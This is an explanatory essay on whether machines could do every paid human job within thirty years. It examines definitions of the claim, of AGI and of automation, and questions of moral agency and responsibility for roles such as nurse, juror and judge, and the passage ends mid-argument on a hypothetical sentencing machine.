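# Could AI do any paid human job within thirty years? The arguments, and the case against complacency

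## What it means to say a machine could do any paid job

Whether machines could one day do all paid work is one of the oldest questions in artificial intelligence (AI), and several of the field's founders expected that they would. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, spoke at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2016. According to Rice's press release for the talk, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), he expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within thirty years. The next question in the release was whether the global economy could adapt to more than 50 percent unemployment. Vardi doubted that a life of pure leisure would be good for people even if the economy could support it.

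The thirty-year timeframe and the word "job" come from the university's paraphrase of Vardi. In the university's quotation, he spoke of machines that outperform humans "at almost any task" and gave no year. He was more cautious in *The Future of Work*, his column in Communications of the ACM, where he wrote that by 2045 machines would be able to do "much of the work that humans can do" and that he did not expect them to do all of it soon. A few lines later, he asked what people will do if machines can do almost any work that humans can. Fortune (2016) reported that he said "almost everything" at the 2016 meeting. These phrases describe different amounts of work, so evidence that settles the question for one may not settle it for the others.

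A more exact version, which we can call the capability claim, is that for any job people now do for pay, someone could build a machine by about 2056, thirty years from 2026, that does it as well and as cheaply. This goes further than Vardi did because it allows no exceptions, and it does not include a prediction about unemployment.

### Tasks and occupations

"Job" can mean a task or an occupation. A task is one piece of work, such as taking a patient's blood pressure. An occupation is the set of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do.

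A hospital nurse's job, for example, combines several kinds of work. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 27 tasks for registered nurses. Some are desk work, such as recording vital signs, keeping reports and interpreting diagnostic tests. Others must be done in person, such as giving medication, preparing patients for examinations and setting out sterile instruments. Many mainly involve other people, such as supervising less-skilled staff or teaching families how to prevent disease. This mixture is typical of the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 98.1 percent of registered nurses had to use a keyboard in 2022, while 45 percent of O*NET's respondents said they worked so close to others that they were nearly touching.

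A machine that does 26 of the 27 nursing tasks cannot do the whole job, although a hospital that owns one may need fewer nurses. A machine that does all 27 might still not be able to do the job. In a couple of minutes, a nurse may give a patient a pill, notice that the patient is confused, check the chart, change the care plan and call the physician. These are several tasks on the list, and much of the skill lies in knowing when to switch between them. O*NET lists some of this skill under abilities, including the ability to tell that something is wrong or likely to go wrong.

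Reliability is another reason why success at individual tasks does not guarantee success at an occupation. Suppose a machine gets each task right 99 times in 100, and a shift contains 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance of a shift without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Nurses make mistakes too, so the fair standard is their error rate, not perfection. But 57 percent of O*NET's respondents called the consequences of error in this work extremely serious, and a success rate that sounds excellent for one task may be unacceptable over a week on the ward.

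However, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing the same thing people did. If sensors track a patient's vital signs continuously, nobody has to go round and write them down, and the task disappears without any machine having learned to do it the nurse's way. The 27 tasks describe how people do nursing, so it is fairer to compare results, by checking whether patients get care that is as good for the same money or less.

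### Capability, adoption and displacement

Vardi's press release moves from a prediction about what machines will be able to do to a prediction about how many people will be out of work. That inference takes two steps, and either can fail.

From here on, capability means what someone could build. Adoption means the actual use of a machine for a job, and displacement means people losing paid work because machines do it.

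A machine may be able to do a job and still not be used for it. In nursing, for example, the law requires a licence or registration. Even if a laboratory built a machine that handled the night shift as well as a nurse and for less money, hospitals would go on hiring nurses if no authority would license the machine, if patients refused it, or if managers were unwilling to reorganise the ward around it.

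Doctors who read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, have already adopted automated readings without being displaced by them, as described in Nilsson (2010), a history of AI. By 2005, the digital machines of all the major manufacturers could produce diagnostic statements along with the trace. Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist at Cornell, reviewed such devices and reported that two expert cardiologists had to revise 7.8 percent of one machine's readings of heart rhythm in 3,954 patients without pacemakers. The software had taken over a first reading, but physicians still had to check it and sometimes overrule it.

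People can also lose work to technology even when no machine can match their skill. The car put makers of buggy whips out of work by removing the need for whips. An employer may also replace staff with a machine that does the job worse, if it is cheap enough. So neither widespread job losses nor full employment would show whether machines could do any paid job.

The 2016 session shows how easily the steps can be conflated. According to Fortune, the scientists there expected driving to be entirely autonomous in 25 years and noted that 10 percent of US jobs involve operating a vehicle. Estimating job losses from those figures requires assuming that owners will buy the vehicles, that regulators will allow them on the road, and that driving is the whole job. The last assumption is doubtful for a courier who carries parcels up the stairs, and plainly false for a plumber.

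### Nilsson's employment test

A decade before Vardi's talk, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and an early leader of AI, proposed judging the whole field by paid jobs. His 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* suggested replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, with an "employment test." In the central passage, reprinted by the Foresight Institute, Nilsson says that AI programs must be able to do the jobs humans ordinarily do to pass, and he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

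Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). His sample of 22 includes computer programmer and proofreader, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected some colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of those things.

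Later in the same article, Nilsson changed the test to measure only capability. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, quotes the passage. Nilsson noticed that many of today's jobs will probably vanish, as making buggy whips did. Counting the jobs that machines have actually taken over would be misleading, because some jobs would disappear before anyone had a reason to automate them. He therefore proposed to test whether "we have the capability to automate" today's jobs, even if no one does so.

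Two of its details are still rough. The first is how to count the fraction of jobs. If every job title counts once, a geographer weighs as much as a retail salesperson, although far more people work in shops, and machines could pass half the titles while leaving most workers' jobs untouched, or the reverse. The second is how to check whether a machine can do a job. MIRI suggests a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Davis gives a good reason to be wary of that. Examiners design these tests for people and assume that anyone who takes one has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a nursing exam can almost certainly also find the bathroom and recognise a joke, but nobody can assume that about a machine with the same marks, so the work itself is better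 evidence than the exam.

### The survey definitions, clause by clause

The most careful definitions come from surveys of researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore aspects of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself.

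"Unaided" means that no person does part of the job. If software drafts a care plan and a nurse corrects it before signing, the software has not done the task unaided, even if the plan is excellent. A machine may presumably use tools, since nurses use thermometers and computers.

"Better and more cheaply" means a machine must beat human workers on both quality and cost. A robot surgeon that outperforms every human surgeon at ten times their pay fails this test, and so does a free program that gives poor advice. The capability claim is a little easier to satisfy, because the machine only has to match humans on quality and cost. The cost it has to match or beat also varies by job. A robot that costs 30 dollars an hour to run is far cheaper than a surgeon but probably no cheaper than an American dishwasher, so some work that people think of as simple may be among the last to be automated. The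 machine's full cost also includes repairs, supervision and the damage from its errors.

The question's wording, "feasibility, not adoption", distinguishes what machines could do from whether people use them. When Grace and colleagues asked about single tasks, they defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the thing in less than a year if it chose to, so the machine does not have to exist yet. The capability claim could therefore be true in 2056 even if offices were still full of people. This makes the claim hard to test, since nobody is going to build machines for 1,500 occupations just to check it.

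The instruction also seems hard to follow. Respondents put even odds on FAOL about seventy years later than on HLMI, although machines that can do every task should presumably be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suspect that some people may have read the occupations question as being about adoption, despite its wording, or that people think of physical handling when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time before the FAOL question, which may have shifted their expectations.

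The clause about human advantage excludes the parts of a job where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A machine might weigh evidence as well as any juror, but a court wants a person. The clause usually excludes only part of a job. For a nurse, it excludes some patients' preference for a human at the bedside, but a machine would still have to match the nurse's skill at calming a frightened patient. The capability claim needs the same clause, because otherwise jury service alone would refute it. But the clause can be abused, since anyone who counts every difficult part of every job as "human advantage" can make the claim true by definition. Which jobs really need a person is a separate dispute.

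A last condition appears only in the HLMI question. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A great war or a worldwide ban that stopped research would therefore not prove their forecasts wrong. The capability claim doesn't include this assumption, so anyone who takes a probability for it from HLMI answers should lower that probability to account for disasters and bans.

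### Stronger and weaker versions

People who seem to disagree about the automation of all work are often defending different versions of the idea. These versions differ mainly in four choices.

The first question is how many jobs the claim covers, and Nilsson was not consistent about this. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, took a practical goal for their own research from his 2005 article. In that article's abstract, Nilsson wrote that human-level AI implies the automation of "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". "Most" allows for hundreds of exceptions, but a single occupation that machines still cannot do after 2056 would refute the capability claim, which covers "any" job, without refuting Vardi's claim about "almost any" job.

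"Any paid job" also includes physical work. A claim about computer work alone would cover Nilsson's proofreader but not his dishwasher. It would also cover only part of the work in many occupations, such as nursing, so there are fewer "computer jobs" than the number of people who use a keyboard at work would suggest.

Whether "any paid job" means today's jobs or future ones matters most for conclusions about employment. In his 2010 book, Nilsson wrote of machines that can do "what we now pay humans to do". The word "now" gives a fixed list of jobs to check against, but someone can accept that machines will be able to do every job on the 2026 list and still expect people to be earning a living in 2056 at work nobody has thought of yet.

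The remaining choice is whether the claim requires a single machine that can do every job or only that, for each job, there is some machine that can do it. The single-machine version is more ambitious. It implies the other version, but the reverse does not hold, because a thousand specialised machines could cover a thousand jobs even if each could do only one.

Nilsson argued for the ambitious version as a research plan. He wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach, as they teach apprentices, and he thought special-purpose systems were the wrong route. In his 2008 lecture slides he quoted Alan Turing on why a single computer is enough: once a universal machine exists, programming replaces the engineering of separate machines for separate jobs. That is a serious practical point. The modest version is easier to satisfy in logic, but if it takes a separate engineering project for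 each of 1,500 occupations, thirty years may be too short, and a general system may turn out to be the quicker way to get there. (Turing's point is about computation. A universal program still needs hands to wash dishes.)

| Version | How many jobs | Physical work | Which jobs | One machine or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi in Communications of the ACM | "much of the work", by 2045 | yes (driving, delivery) | work that humans can do | open |
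| Employment test | all to pass; a fraction for progress | yes | a list of existing jobs | one teachable system preferred |
| HLMI | every task | not spelled out | no limit to today's tasks | open |
| FAOL | every occupation | yes, judging by the examples | no limit to today's occupations | many allowed |
| Capability claim | any job | yes | today's jobs | many allowed |

The capability claim therefore requires that machines be able to do any existing paid job, including physical work. It doesn't require that they be able to do new jobs, and it allows different machines to do different jobs.

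### The argument in steps

The case for the claim can now go into four lines.

1. No paid work is beyond machines in principle.
2. Machines are advancing across the kinds of work that people do for pay.
3. The gap that remains can close by about 2056.
4. Therefore the capability claim is likely, or at least a serious possibility.

This argument is not a proof, and its premises support different parts of the conclusion. The "in principle" premise is needed because the claim is about "any" job. If no possible machine could do a particular job, progress on other jobs would not make the claim true. The premise about advances has to hold for every kind of work, since quick progress in programming is weak evidence about roofing. Only the third premise sets a date, and most of the disagreement among informed people is probably about that premise.

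Nilsson gave a reason to expect steady effort on the remaining gap. As long as machines promise to be cheaper than employees, he wrote, there will be "a strong and irresistible urge" to build ones that can do paid human work. He was surely right that money is a powerful motive. But that is only a reason to think people will keep trying, and some goals have taken more than thirty years of effort to reach.

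The conclusion has two strengths because "can close" is weaker than "will close". Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives 90 percent to the claim that nothing is beyond machines in principle, 90 percent to broad advances given that, and 50 percent to the gap closing by 2056 given both. Multiplying these gives about 40 percent. This person's overall probability should be slightly higher, because the claim might come true by a route the premises leave out, such as a late breakthrough after years of uneven progress. Forty percent is too low for "likely" but far more than enough for "a serious possibility", which would still hold with a much lower probability for the last step.

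Vardi also concluded that society should confront the question "before it is upon us". The four lines do not establish this. Someone who accepts a 40 percent chance may still think it too early to prepare, since preparation costs money and may be for a future that never arrives, while someone who puts the chance at 10 percent may want to start immediately. Whether the argument calls for action now depends on how much harm waiting would do.

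## Whether doing every job requires general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can learn and perform across very different domains, including unfamiliar ones. Automating all work may not require AGI, because the capability claim allows a different machine for every job, and it isn't obvious that a large enough collection of specialists would amount to a general intelligence. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away may therefore not have to reject the capability claim. The two can still sound like the same event. MIRI, for example, lists Nilsson's employment test among possible definitions of AGI, as a harder standard than a robot that enrols at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

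### Definitions of AGI

The best-known economic definition comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" leaves room for a workforce of specialists. If every job had a machine that did it better than people and without supervision, that would be AGI under the charter, even if no machine could do two jobs. (The capability claim only requires machines to match people, so a workforce that merely equalled them would fall slightly short.)

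The charter's definition is also easier to meet than the capability claim, because "most" is weaker than "any" and the definition measures work by value. Machines that outperformed people at all highly paid desk work might qualify before anyone had automated dishwashing. The company has not kept to one wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans", which is not an economic test, and a collection of specialists could well fail it.

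*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas, including general knowledge, reasoning, long-term memory storage and vision, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Each area is worth 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling a draft of a novel the user showed it the day before. The scores date from October 2025, so newer models may do better.

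Under this definition, a collection of specialist AIs is not an AGI unless someone joins them into one system that passes in all ten areas. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. The capability claim is much closer to Replacement AI than to AGI, and they say Replacement AI could arrive before or after AGI.

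In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (what its builders put in at the start), its experience, and how far new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two programs start with the same priors and reach the same skill at chess, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other a hundred million, the first is more intelligent. Chollet warns that, given unlimited priors or experience, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can barely generalise. To judge whether a machine was intelligent, he would therefore need to know how much engineering and data each job took, as well as which jobs it could do.

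*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that a notion as sprawling as intelligence reduces to efficient learning. It does grant that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

### One machine per occupation

Suppose that by 2056 engineers have built a separate machine for each of the several hundred occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's official list. Each machine can do only its own job, so the nursing machine can't proofread. The capability claim would then be true, at least for that list, but would any of these machines, or all of them together, be generally intelligent?

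At first sight, doing every job does not require general intelligence, because each job could have its own narrow system, and several hundred such systems would be no more general than one. The classic narrow system, according to Adams and colleagues, is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy, but moving its technology to a call centre would have required new programming and people to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person each time she faces a new sort of task.

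However, a machine that covers a whole occupation can't be as narrow as Deep Blue. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Foresight Institute points out that the job of a maid or housekeeping cleaner includes that challenge and more. *From Here to Human-Level AI*, by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, contrasts bounded situations with the "common sense" situation that human-level AI has to handle. A chess program's designers know in advance which facts can matter, but nobody can list every fact that might matter on a hospital ward, such as a visitor's remark or a wet floor. The nursing machine would therefore need a good deal of common sense, even if it had never learned to proofread. It might still fail a calculus test, so it need not be an AGI in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, but calling it "narrow"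 would be misleading.

Suppose a new job appears, such as inspecting household robots for safety. A former electrician could probably learn it in a few weeks, but none of the existing machines can do it, because each was built for something else. A milder form of the problem arises when an old job changes. Nurses already have to learn new drugs and equipment, so a nursing machine that couldn't do so would fail at the job as it is today. Even a machine that could keep up with those changes might need to be rebuilt if the job changed a lot.

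Machines could do the rebuilding. Programmers, engineers and AI researchers are paid workers, and by assumption machines do their jobs as well and as cheaply as people. The workforce therefore includes machines that can design, train and test a machine for the new job. They might fail, because the job might need something that neither human nor machine engineers know how to build, but several hundred earlier successes would be a good reason to expect another. So the collection of machines can extend itself to new jobs even if no single machine in it can learn a second job.

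The argument that doing every job requires general intelligence depends on those jobs including AI research and engineering. Machines that did every other job could produce nearly everything people produce today, but they would need human engineers whenever the work changed.

Whether the whole collection is generally intelligent depends on the definition. It roughly meets OpenAI's definition. Under Chollet's, the answer depends on how much time and data the machines need to learn each new skill. If they need a year-long project and a million examples to learn what the electrician picks up in three weeks, they are less intelligent than the electrician by that definition, no matter how many jobs they can do.

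### Drexler's services and Nilsson's apprentices

The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out a detailed version of this picture at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that AI would develop into "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services CAIS* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. The job ends once the text is translated, although doing it well may take enormous knowledge of the world. Complex services call on simpler ones, much as ordinary software does.

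One of these services is developing new services. This includes interpreting what people want, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after use. Drexler expected developers to automate these steps gradually, until AI services could cover new tasks as they came up.

Drexler's account relies on separating learning from competence. The two go together in people; a nurse, for example, learns on the ward where she works. AI developers can train a system in one place, freeze it, and release copies that do the work without learning anything. A translation program therefore doesn't need the machinery for learning aircraft design. Developers can then pool the experience of all the copies to train the next version. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers could learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

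Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), includes general intelligence, which he equates with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He rejects the assumption that this ability must belong to a single agent with goals of its own, but he doesn't claim that machines could do every job without it. He bases his model on how people develop software, and in 2019 part of it was still a forecast. He expected fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight "for some time to come", and as long as they do, machines can't do every paid job.

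Nilsson's teachable general system is the opposite design. In the 2005 passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he proposed starting it with minimal, although still extensive, built-in capabilities, including the ability to improve through learning. Adams and colleagues similarly require an AGI to take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, though it may drastically change its own structure. In his 2008 lecture slides, Nilsson asked, but did not answer, whether combining separate skills such as game playing, speech recognition and expert judgment would produce human-level AI.

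The best argument for Nilsson's design is probably cost. Suppose, for illustration, that developing a specialised machine for one occupation costs 50 million dollars. That is 50 dollars per worker in an occupation with a million workers, but 50,000 dollars per worker in one with a thousand, and much of the cost recurs whenever the job changes enough to need a new machine. Covering 800 occupations this way would cost 40 billion dollars. If a general system could learn each job for 100,000 dollars, teaching it all 800 would cost 80 million, so it would be cheaper even if it cost 39 billion to build. Rare tasks within an occupation raise the same difficulty. An emergency that a nurse sees once in ten years provides little data for a specialised system and little reason for anyone to pay for one.

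Drexler can reasonably reply that specialised services can share components, such as vision and language, and that automated development would make each new service cheaper. If a development service could produce a new specialist for 100,000 dollars, Nilsson's advantage would disappear. But a service that can do this for any job is itself very general. The cost argument therefore gives good reason to expect generality somewhere in the system, but it does not show that the machine doing the job has to be general.

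The record since 2019 doesn't settle which design will win. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. These language models look like a mixture of the two designs. One trained model can translate, program and tutor, as Nilsson hoped, but GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which suggests that it was not learning on the job as an apprentice would.

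### General intelligence without the ability to do the jobs

Someone can also be generally intelligent and unable to do most jobs, as nearly every adult is. Very few people, for example, could perform surgery tomorrow. Drexler makes the same point about machines, arguing that a fully general learning algorithm would make it possible to learn any particular skill but would not supply one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure cognitive abilities, not economically valuable specialised know-how. Training could close this gap, and the capability claim would allow a different copy to be trained for each job. Other gaps may be harder to close.

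One reason general intelligence may not be enough to do every job is the lack of a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their test of general intelligence because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. A program on a server could score 100 percent on the test and still be unable to wash a plate. The program might help design a robot that could, but the robot would still have to be good enough and cheap enough to replace a human dishwasher.

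Whether a system that can't learn continually could be an AGI is partly a matter of definition. Drexler observes that we would still recognise the intelligence of a brilliant scientist who had lost the ability to form long-term memories. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a machine with the same deficit could reach 90 percent but never 100, and they warn that the high total would hide a crippling weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as sufficient ability in every area, because an extreme deficit in one usually impairs the whole person. The score depends heavily on the choice of average, since nine perfect scores and a zero have an arithmetic mean of 90 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

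Drexler seems right about the word "intelligent", but for jobs the weakness in memory matters more than the word. Written records can make up for some of it. A nurse who starts a shift with unfamiliar patients relies on the chart, and a machine could do the same. A hotel manager who forgot every conversation with staff and suppliers overnight would need very thorough notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that giving a model ever more text to read at once fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

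A system with general intelligence might also lack the reliability and independence that jobs can require. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by cognitive breadth excludes autonomous agency and does not settle whether performance on request is enough. A system might answer every test question correctly and still be unable to run a hospital ward overnight, where much of the work is noticing things nobody has asked about. It might also make things up. GPT-5 scored zero out of four on avoiding false statements of fact, and an employer may not be able to use a worker who usually does excellent work but sometimes invents a dosage.

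### Which implications hold

Neither the capability claim nor AGI in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense implies the other. Under OpenAI's definition, machines that could do every job would come very close to AGI, but AGI might still be unable to do many jobs. If "every job" includes AI research and engineering, the capability claim implies that machines could create new skills about as well as human engineers can. It doesn't imply that one machine could do so alone, or that it would learn as efficiently as a person.

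A sceptic about AGI can therefore accept the capability claim if they doubt only that machines will have a single human-like mind. Anyone who doubts that machines will ever do original research has to reject the claim, because research is a paid job. A low score on a test of general intelligence is only weak evidence against the claim, since specialised machines might still do the work.

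## Moral agency, accountability and jobs that seem to need a person

Many people would say that a machine couldn't do a judge's job even if it had every skill a judge needs. A judge has to answer for what she decides, and it is hard to see how a machine could. If these people are right, the capability claim is false for at least one job, however good machines become.

This objection is about moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons and be rightly held responsible for what you do. Brey (2014) describes the traditional view that moral agents know right from wrong and choose their actions freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds that, on most accounts, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it, could consider the possible consequences, and were free to choose.

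### What moral agency is not

Making morally acceptable decisions is not enough for moral agency. A cash machine that refuses to pay a thief does the right thing, but only because its designers made it secure. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. A kind neighbour would offer because the person is struggling. For the robot, she says, the struggle triggers an instruction rather than providing a reason to help.

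Consciousness is not enough for moral agency either. A newborn feels pain, but nobody blames it for waking its parents. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is necessary.

Legal liability is also distinct from moral blame. A court can order a company to pay for an injury even if nobody there did anything wrong, and a friend who breaks a promise may deserve blame but owe nothing in law. Parliament could give a machine legal personality and an insurance policy, which would settle who pays for any damage it causes without making it a moral agent.

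### Whether a machine could be a moral agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that machines can be moral agents without minds, free will or responsibility. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something counts as an agent depends on which features an observer chooses to describe, which they call the "level of abstraction". The observer then sets a moral threshold on those features. They call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

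A hospital pump that adjusts drug doses and learns from the results would be evil, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, if its threshold were the maximum safe dose and it gave one overdose. They don't mean that the pump would deserve blame. They compare artificial agents to dogs, which can save a life or damage property. Owners can correct a dog without thinking it morally responsible. Engineers can likewise modify or delete a harmful program before anyone has worked out which human was at fault.

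Véliz replies that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent without also treating it as responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that a program can look autonomous to its users while its designers can see that it follows a table it cannot modify. It argues that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. Part of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means, since both sides deny that the machine is responsible. But people want a judge to bear responsibility, and even if Floridi and Sanders are right, they have not shown that a machine can.

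In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that machines are not moral agents because they don't act in the full sense. On the standard account, an action starts with an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act. These cause the agent to do something, which has an effect on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that computers meet every condition except having these mental states. If software turns off a life-support machine, its internal state has caused an event that harms a patient, but the software never intended anything.

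Johnson argues that intention comes from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intention to. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, and that we have no way of knowing whether unpredictable behaviour in a computer is like it in the way that matters. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that machines are moral agents, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they can never be.

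Véliz thinks machines lack feeling. A "moral zombie" would behave exactly like a person, giving to charity and betraying its friends, but would feel nothing. If you told it that it was hurting you by standing on your foot, it would move. But Véliz doubts it would be responding to the reason you gave, since it has never felt pain. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

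Some of Véliz's supporting evidence is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but people now argue with chatbots every day and get different answers as a result. This doesn't refute her main argument, because a zombie's answers would change too. That argument depends on the premise that nobody can understand harm without having felt any, which people who think moral agency is a matter of behaviour will deny. Véliz also warns that blaming algorithms would let their designers escape responsibility, which is a strong reason not to treat machines as responsible but doesn't show whether they are.

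According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Sullins argues that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could carry out a human nurse's duties on its own and understood its role and responsibilities in the health system. If he is right, a robot that could do the whole job would also be a moral agent, and the problem would disappear. Véliz would presumably reply that the robot only seems to understand.

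There is no decisive argument either way on whether a future machine could be a moral agent. But if the sceptics are right and none ever will be, how many jobs would machines be unable to do for that reason?

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if a learning machine can't be responsible for what it does, there may be no suitable person to hold responsible either. Normally, the manufacturer states in the operating manual what a device will do, which passes control of it to the operator and settles who is responsible. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

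A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and nobody in the building told the lift to do it, so Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

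Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The more the decision was the aircraft's own, the less fair it seems to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and he doesn't think we can meaningfully blame the aircraft. Yet he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because that is the least we owe to our enemies and their families. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. His conclusion would hold even if the aircraft made fewer mistakes than human pilots, so the argument is about whether we may give machines this job, however well they can do it.

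One way to fill the gap is to hold people responsible for deploying the machine. Johnson says that people who design or use a program whose behaviour they can't foresee are taking a risk, and should be careful about what they put into the world. She compares this to a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

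The other option is for someone to volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give the families someone to hold to account, but it is less clear that the volunteer would deserve the blame rather than just having agreed to take the punishment.

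Learning machines may also be less novel in this respect than Matthias suggests. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any one person. Hospitals kept using computer-controlled radiotherapy anyway, so difficulty in assigning blame probably won't keep machines out of most jobs.

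### A doctor, a juror and a priest

A doctor who signs for a treatment chooses it and accepts responsibility for it. A machine might make the choice while the doctor still signs and accepts responsibility. Matthias considers this arrangement for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, and rejects it because the system was meant for places with no expert to check it.

Even an expert's check may be a formality. Suppose a doctor has to sign 300 recommendations a day and knows that the machine is right more often than she is. She has little reason to overrule it and no time to look for one. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's reading because they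 assumed that its more sophisticated computer system gave it better information. Doctors employed mainly to take the blame would still have paid jobs, but a hospital wouldn't need many of them.

Jurors have surprisingly little accountability, although it seems even more central to their role. English and American courts don't punish jurors for their verdicts, and jurors usually don't have to explain them. They qualify mainly by being members of the community that is judging one of its own, and a fully accountable machine would still not be a fellow citizen. For this reason, the survey definition of full automation set jury service aside.

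A machine might one day give sermons and counsel as well as a priest does, but a priest also administers sacraments. In the Catholic Church only a priest can give absolution, and only a baptised man can become a priest. On the Church's teaching, a machine that recited the words perfectly would absolve nobody. But the same rule excludes every woman, so being excluded is not evidence of a lack of ability. A change of doctrine could remove the rule, however capable machines turn out to be, but improving the machines would not.

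The judge is the hardest of these cases because her work combines difficult reasoning with public office and the power to imprison someone for years.

### The sentencing machine

Suppose a country picks its best sentencing judge and tests a machine against her. For five years, both receive the same files and recordings of the same hearings, without access to each other's rulings. After 10,000 cases, the machine's sentences and written reasons match hers as closely as her own match each other when she unknowingly decides the same case twice. The machine is also cheaper. Is it doing the judge's job, or only producing the same rulings?

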